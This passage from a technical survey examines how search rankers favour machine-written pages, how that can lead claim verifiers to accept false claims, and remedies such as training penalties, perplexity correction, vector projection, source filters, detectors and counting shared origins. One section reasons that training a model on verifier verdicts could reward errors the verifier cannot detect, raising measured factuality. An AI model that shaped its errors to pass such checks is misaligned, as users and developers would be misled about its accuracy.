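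Other results suggest that verdicts can stay stable when the retrieved documents change. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) studied HerO, a claim checker in which a language model writes a hypothetical fact-checking article about the claim and the system then searches with it. The researchers instructed the model to slant these articles in different directions. About half of the retrieved documents differed between conditions, yet the verdicts changed little. In this study the ranker did choose the evidence, from a collection without planted falsehoods. If most of the documents agreed on the facts, swapping one for another would probably not change the verdict, and neither would rewriting one without changing its meaning.

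In their experiment, too, Yu and colleagues found that the answering model hardly ever cited the falsified pages that BM25 had ranked in its top ten. They describe the model as a final filter. But those pages came from clickbait drafts and competed with better pages, whereas a shared error may appear in a well-written page when the verifier has no better information on the subject. If the verifier's language model has the same misconception as the page, its own knowledge can't filter out the error either.

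### The missing experiment

No published study appears to follow the whole path from a ranker's preference for machine-written text to a claim verifier's verdict. Yu and colleagues come closest, since they measured the pool, the top ten results, the citations and the accuracy of the answers in one experiment. But they studied question answering, and their generated pages differed from the originals in keywords and content as well as authorship. The other experiments cover either the ranking or the reading of evidence, and combining their figures would be unsafe. For example, the 41% from *The Facade of Truth* applies to fabricated evidence that the model has already been given.

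A full test would run one verifier twice on the same false claims and the same pages, once with its normal ranker and once with the advantage of machine-written text removed, and compare the rates of false support. The test needs pages that people and models wrote independently. In the usual paired collections, each machine-written page has a human-written version with the same facts, so removing the advantage would mostly swap one version for the other. The test also needs reliable labels for who wrote each page and whether it repeats the error, which are hard to obtain for real web pages.

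### What a reward would reinforce

None of the experiments used the verdicts as a reward, so the consequences for training are inferred from these results. If false support occurred at random, it would act mostly as noise in the reward. A given false claim would sometimes earn credit and sometimes lose it, and over many training examples the model would still learn to avoid it.

If many pages repeat a false claim, the search would keep returning similar pages, and the claim would be supported nearly every time the model made it. Training would then discourage errors peculiar to one model but leave shared errors in place, or strengthen them. If the pages that state the truth rank too low to enter the evidence set, the false version of a claim could receive a higher reward than the true one.

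The model's measured factuality could still rise during training, because its remaining errors would increasingly be ones that the verifier can't detect. If people then published the model's answers, those pages could support the same errors in later searches, though this is speculation. A developer could test for the effect by checking the model's claims before and after training against sources the verifier can't search. If the false claims that remain after training are disproportionately ones that machine-written pages repeat, the reward has probably helped preserve them.

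## What removing the preference would and would not repair

If a preference for machine-written text can lead a verifier to accept false claims, removing the preference is an obvious remedy. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the retriever's training, its relevance scores or its passage vectors. Another proposal is to change the language model that writes the text.

### A penalty during training

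Dai and colleagues add a second term to the training loss. They have a language model rewrite the relevant training passages, so that each query comes with a human-written passage and its machine-written twin. The new loss is

loss = ranking loss + α × Σ max(0, score of machine twin − score of human twin)

If the machine twin scores 5.3 and the human twin 5.0, the pair adds 0.3α to the loss, where α is the weight of the penalty. The pair adds nothing if the human twin scores at least as high as the machine twin. The table gives Relative Δ at k = 1 on SciFact, in percent, for two dense retrievers.

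| α | ANCE, Llama 2 | ANCE, ChatGPT | BERM, Llama 2 | BERM, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | −47.0 | −31.4 | −37.0 | −32.8 |
| 0.0001 | −47.0 | −11.4 | −36.4 | −10.9 |
| 0.0005 | +14.9 | +48.1 | −4.8 | +17.6 |
| 0.001 | +76.5 | +73.8 | +29.8 | +47.6 |
| 0.005 | +113.0 | +129.5 | +91.9 | +92.7 |
| 0.01 | +134.7 | +134.7 | +79.1 | +87.1 |

The penalty reduces the preference for machine-written text, but it easily overshoots and makes the retriever favor human-written text. When ANCE ranked a relevant abstract first, it was the human-written version 38% of the time without the penalty and 84% of the time with the largest weight. The formula allows this because it penalizes only cases where the machine rewrite outscores the human original. Penalizing the gap in either direction would push the two scores toward equality.

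The right weight also seems to depend on which model wrote the rewrites. At α = 0.0005, ANCE was close to neutral between human-written text and Llama 2's, but clearly favoured human-written text over ChatGPT's. With only 300 claims, some of that difference could be chance. The open web contains text from many models, so a single weight might not make a retriever neutral towards all of them.

The penalty did not harm retrieval in the one check that Dai and colleagues report. On the human-written SciFact abstracts alone, ranking quality held up for ANCE and improved for BERM. But the method requires retraining the retriever, so a verifier that relies on Google cannot use it.

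### Correcting scores for perplexity

Wang and colleagues leave the retriever as it is and adjust its scores. Their method, Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), starts with 128 training queries, each with a relevant human-written passage. Llama 2 rewrites the passages, the retriever scores both versions, and BERT measures their perplexity. The regression described earlier then estimates β₂, the supposed effect of perplexity on the score. For every later query,

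corrected score = original score − β₂ × perplexity

Because β₂ is normally negative, the correction raises scores, and raises them most for unpredictable text. For ANCE on web searches, it typically raises an original's score by about 0.2 more than its rewrite's. A search system can compute the perplexity of each passage in advance, so the correction adds little work at search time.

The researchers estimated β₂ on web searches (DL19) and applied the same value to two other datasets. The table gives Relative Δ at k = 3, in percent, before and after the correction.

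| Retriever | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → +5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → +29.2 |
| RoBERTa | −36.3 → +4.5 | −48.1 → −10.5 | −30.9 → +32.1 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → +35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → +26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → +23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → +1.6 |
| coCondenser | −19.0 → +9.6 | −68.0 → −45.4 | −6.0 → +1.1 |

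The correction moved all 18 results towards human-written text, but often by too little or too much. On TREC-COVID, every retriever still favoured the rewrites. On SCIDOCS, five of the six had been nearly neutral, and the correction gave three of those a clear preference for human-written text. In five of the 18 cases, the preference was larger after the correction than before. The size of the correction depends on the perplexity gap, which is similar across these datasets, but the preference varies a great deal.

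Ranking quality usually fell only slightly. NDCG@3, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose in four cases and fell by less than two points in 13. In the remaining case, BERT on TREC-COVID, it dropped from 53.7 to 45.9.

The results on SciFact are more encouraging for fact checking. Wang and colleagues kept the value of β₂ from DL19 and tested rewrites by Llama 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The preference shrank in 19 of 24 combinations of retriever and language model, and NDCG@3 never fell by more than 1.3 points.

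CDC is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing who wrote a passage, but it therefore also moves plainly worded human pages down the ranking and garbled pages up. Passages that MS MARCO's editors marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the others, so favouring unpredictable text partly works against relevance. Wang and colleagues raise the idea of a threshold below which perplexity would stop affecting the score, which would confine the correction to unusually predictable text.

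### Removing the machine direction

Besides changing the negatives used in training, Huang and colleagues tested a remedy that changes the stored passage vectors. It uses the machine direction, the average shift in a passage's vector when a language model rewrites the passage. Let n be that direction, scaled to length 1, and v the vector of any passage. The new vector is

v' = v − (v·n)n

If a passage's vector is v = (1, 2) and the machine direction is n = (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 2.2. Subtracting 2.2n from v gives (−0.32, 0.24), which is at right angles to n. The passage's position along the machine direction then no longer affects its score. The query vectors stay the same, and each passage needs the calculation only once.

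To test whether the direction carries over to new collections, the team estimated it from the 11 collections not under test, using 100 pairs of originals and rewrites from each. On the five datasets in their main test, the projection left between 10% (ANCE) and 67% (DRAGON) of the average preference, depending on the retriever. On all 14 datasets, the range was 13% to 68%.

The low figure for ANCE understates its remaining preference, because opposite preferences cancel out in the average. When direction is ignored, ANCE kept about 39% of its preference across the 14 datasets. The table gives ΔNDSR@5 on the three fact-checking collections before and after the projection.

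| Retriever | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.200 → −0.126 | −0.314 → −0.131 | −0.025 → +0.095 |
| TAS-B | −0.029 → −0.020 | −0.083 → −0.047 | −0.058 → −0.011 |
| coCondenser | −0.037 → −0.027 | −0.153 → −0.091 | −0.049 → +0.010 |
| RetroMAE | −0.010 → +0.013 | −0.105 → −0.018 | −0.048 → +0.010 |
| DRAGON | −0.043 → −0.040 | −0.091 → −0.056 | −0.041 → −0.021 |

The average preference went from −0.086 to −0.031, which lowered the machine-written share of the weighted top five from about 54% to 52%. The clearest failure was ANCE on SciFact, which went from almost no preference to a larger one for human-written text.

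Huang and colleagues also compared the projection with their own implementation of CDC. Across five retrievers and five datasets, 51% of the preference remained after the projection and 64% after CDC. Most of the projection's advantage came from ANCE, which kept 14% of its preference with the projection and 83% with CDC. For TAS-B, RetroMAE and DRAGON, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other. The projection also reduced the preference in 23 of the 25 retriever-dataset combinations when Qwen3-32B wrote the rewrites.

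The published results for the projection cover only source preference, so its effect on retrieval quality is unknown. There is reason to expect some loss, because the machine direction partly coincides with the direction that separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Removing the machine direction may therefore remove information the retriever uses to recognise relevance. Huang and colleagues suggest that future methods could learn several directions at once while preserving relevance.

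### Changing the generator

In *Mitigating Source Bias with LLM Alignment* (2025), Dai, Zhou and colleagues aim to stop retrievers from favouring a language model's text by training that model instead of the retriever.

Language model developers may have little reason to adopt this training, because they would bear the cost while much of the benefit would go to human authors and people who use search engines. Customers who publish machine-written pages to attract visitors want those pages to rank high, so they would have a reason to choose a different model. A company that sells a language model and also runs a search engine has a stronger motive, and a regulator could require the training. Even if developers adopted it, pages already online would keep their advantage, and users could undo the training in any model whose weights are public.

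Retrievers also differ in which text they favour. Machine-written text adjusted to lose its advantage with ANCE could be at a disadvantage with BCE, which already favours human-written text. The developer of a claim verifier would have a clear interest in this adjustment but no control over the models that write web pages.

### Neutrality and truth

Even if these remedies worked perfectly, the ranker still wouldn't distinguish true pages from false ones. Suppose a person and a model each write two pages about Eric Hacker's award, one naming the right award and one naming the wrong award. Making the ranker neutral between human and machine text would not make it favor the correct pages. If the query repeats the false claim, both false pages may still rank above the correct ones.

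A neutral ranker may be one that treats two versions of the same text alike, which is what the remedies aim for. It may also be one that gives machine-written pages a share of the results equal to their share of the pool, which could make the evidence worse.

In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, the pool held equal numbers of original pages and optimised machine-written pages, but BM25 gave the machine-written pages 68% of the top ten. The judge rated 66.8% of the machine-written pages correct, against 51.7% of the originals. If the pages in the top ten were as accurate as their groups overall, about 62% of the evidence was correct. Giving both groups equal exposure would lower that to 59%, and excluding the machine-written pages would lower it to 52%.

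Equal exposure would do more damage with the falsified pages, because both rankers gave them far less exposure than their share of the pool. Forcing either ranker to match that share would have brought in many more falsehoods.

A remedy that corrects only for wording might not change these results much, since the pages also differed in keywords and content. But it could move a mistaken human-written page above a correct machine-written one when their scores are close.

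### Who benefits from neutrality

Some good reasons to want neutral rankers have little to do with truth. Dai and colleagues point out that users may not mind who wrote a page if it is good and answers their question, but that the preference matters if the aim is to credit authors and encourage them to keep writing. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction and add that a rewrite may be more coherent and pleasant to read than its original.

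The argument from credit is strongest when the machine-written page is a rewrite of someone's work, as in the paired experiments. But a neutral ranker would still put the copy first half the time. If the goal is to reward the author, the original should come first whenever both versions are equally useful, so the apparent overshoot in the ANCE results may be closer to the desired policy. The argument is weaker for a machine-written page that did not draw on any particular author's work.

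Verification depends more directly on the diversity of sources than on a retriever's neutrality between human and machine text. Yu and colleagues call search results "deceptively healthy" when answers stay accurate although most of the evidence is machine-written, because the evidence has come to depend on fewer independent sources and accuracy doesn't measure that loss. Removing the preference helps only a little, since human-written copies of one report still provide only one source.

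The alternative is to rank pages by quality, whoever wrote them. This is a better goal for a verifier, since a correct machine-written page is more useful than a mistaken human-written one. But current rankers barely distinguish true passages from false ones, as the test by Wu, Zeng and Ding showed. Until they improve, removing a preference for style at least takes away one irrelevant influence, but it shouldn't count as a check on accuracy.

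### Restricting sources and dates

A verifier can also change which pages it accepts as evidence or how much weight it gives them. The source filter in FACTS & EVIDENCE, a tool by Boonsanong and colleagues, uses a language model to sort websites by hostname into seven categories: news, blog, wiki, social media, scientific or medical article, government website, and other. When a user excludes a category, the tool recalculates its scores. Someone checking medical advice might keep only scientific articles and government websites.

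None of the categories identifies machine-written text, so a news site that publishes machine-written articles counts as news. Still, excluding some types of site should reduce the share of machine-written text, since Visokay and colleagues found that share to be much lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites.

Excluding types of sources can also exclude needed evidence. A verifier limited to government websites, for example, would probably find no evidence about a minor-league pitcher's award. Boonsanong and colleagues found that their tool detected errors better when it used more pieces of evidence. Their experiments varied the amount of evidence and the ranker but not the source types, so the results don't show whether excluding a type improves the verdicts.

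A blunter restriction would be for a verifier to accept only pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which would avoid nearly all machine-written text. This could work well for stable facts, such as an award given years earlier, but it can't help with recent events, and the verifier could support claims that were true in 2022 but are false now. Human errors and copied reports from before the cut-off would remain.

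The date limit is also hard to enforce. Few pages carry a date in their code, and a publisher can change the text of an old page without changing its date. Copies from a web archive are safer because the archive records when it collected them. The experiments on source bias and polluted evidence described so far did not test a date limit, so its effect on false support can only be inferred.

### Filtering out machine-written text

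A detector could remove machine-written pages directly. Its usefulness depends on the share of machine-written pages it misses and the share of human-written pages it wrongly removes.

Open Pangram detects 72.5% of machine-written English text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written English text. If it filtered 100 pages, 24 of them machine-written, it would remove about 17 of the 24, along with three or four of the 76 human-written pages. The seven or so machine-written pages it missed would make up about 8% of the pages that remained.

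The filter would lower the exposure share much more than a neutral ranker could. In the odds model with b = 1.2, removing the preference lowers the share from 27% to 24%, while the filter would lower it to about 10% even with the preference still in place.

These error rates may not last, though. The site classifier in *DeGenTWeb* stopped detecting one website builder's output after an overhaul. Open Pangram is also much weaker in other languages. A filter with a fixed threshold could become less effective unnoticed, because developers don't see the pages it misses.

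Yu and colleagues propose, but did not test, "perplexity filters" that would flag fluent pages with few references before they enter a search index. A filter that relied on low perplexity alone would also tend to remove relevant human-written passages, for the same reason that CDC may lower their rank. To create the falsified pages in their experiment, Yu and colleagues prompted the model to change names and numbers while keeping the text fluent. Human-written pages can contain the same errors, which a detector of machine authorship would not catch.

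A verifier could keep pages that a detector flags as machine-written but give them less weight, or require a second source before accepting a claim that depends on one of them. Correct machine-written pages would then still be available when few other pages address the claim.

### Counting origins instead of pages

Shared errors do the most damage when a verifier treats copies as independent confirmation. FACTS & EVIDENCE, for example, weights all evidence equally and computes

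credibility score = supporting pieces of evidence / all pieces of evidence

Suppose a sentence makes one false claim and the tool finds five pages about it. Three repeat the same mistaken article and two contradict it. The score is 3/5, or 0.6, which the tool shows in green as high credibility. If the three copies counted as one source, the score would be 1/3, or 0.33, which the tool shows in orange as medium.

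The version of the earlier example in which machine-written passages err together illustrates the possible benefit. The verifier now counts all machine-written passages as one vote and accepts the claim only if more than half of the votes support it. The figures include human errors.

| Ranker | Exposure share | One vote per page | One vote for all machine-written pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers machine-written text | 55% | 13.5% | 3.3% |
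| Neutral | 50% | 12.0% | 2.8% |

In this example, making the ranker neutral lowers false support by 1.5 percentage points, while counting origins lowers it by about ten. The example uses invented numbers and favours origin counting, because it assumes that the machine-written passages always err together and that the verifier knows which passages are machine-written. Origin counting can also make a verifier too cautious, since true claims lose votes when the verifier counts independent pages as one. It also does not help if the verifier accepts a claim from a single page.

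The hard part is recognising that pages share an origin. Links and citations can reveal this, as can an unusual detail that several pages repeat. Embedding models can help with close rewrites, whose vectors are usually very similar to those of the originals. But people describing the same event independently may also produce similar text. Yu and colleagues suggest "provenance graphs", but these, like their filters, are still only proposals.

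Some shared errors leave no such trail. If two websites publish the same language model's mistaken answer about Hacker's career, neither page copies the other and there may be no earlier article to find. To trace the error to the model, a verifier would need to know or guess which model wrote each page. Even that might not be enough, because different models sometimes produce the same false claim.
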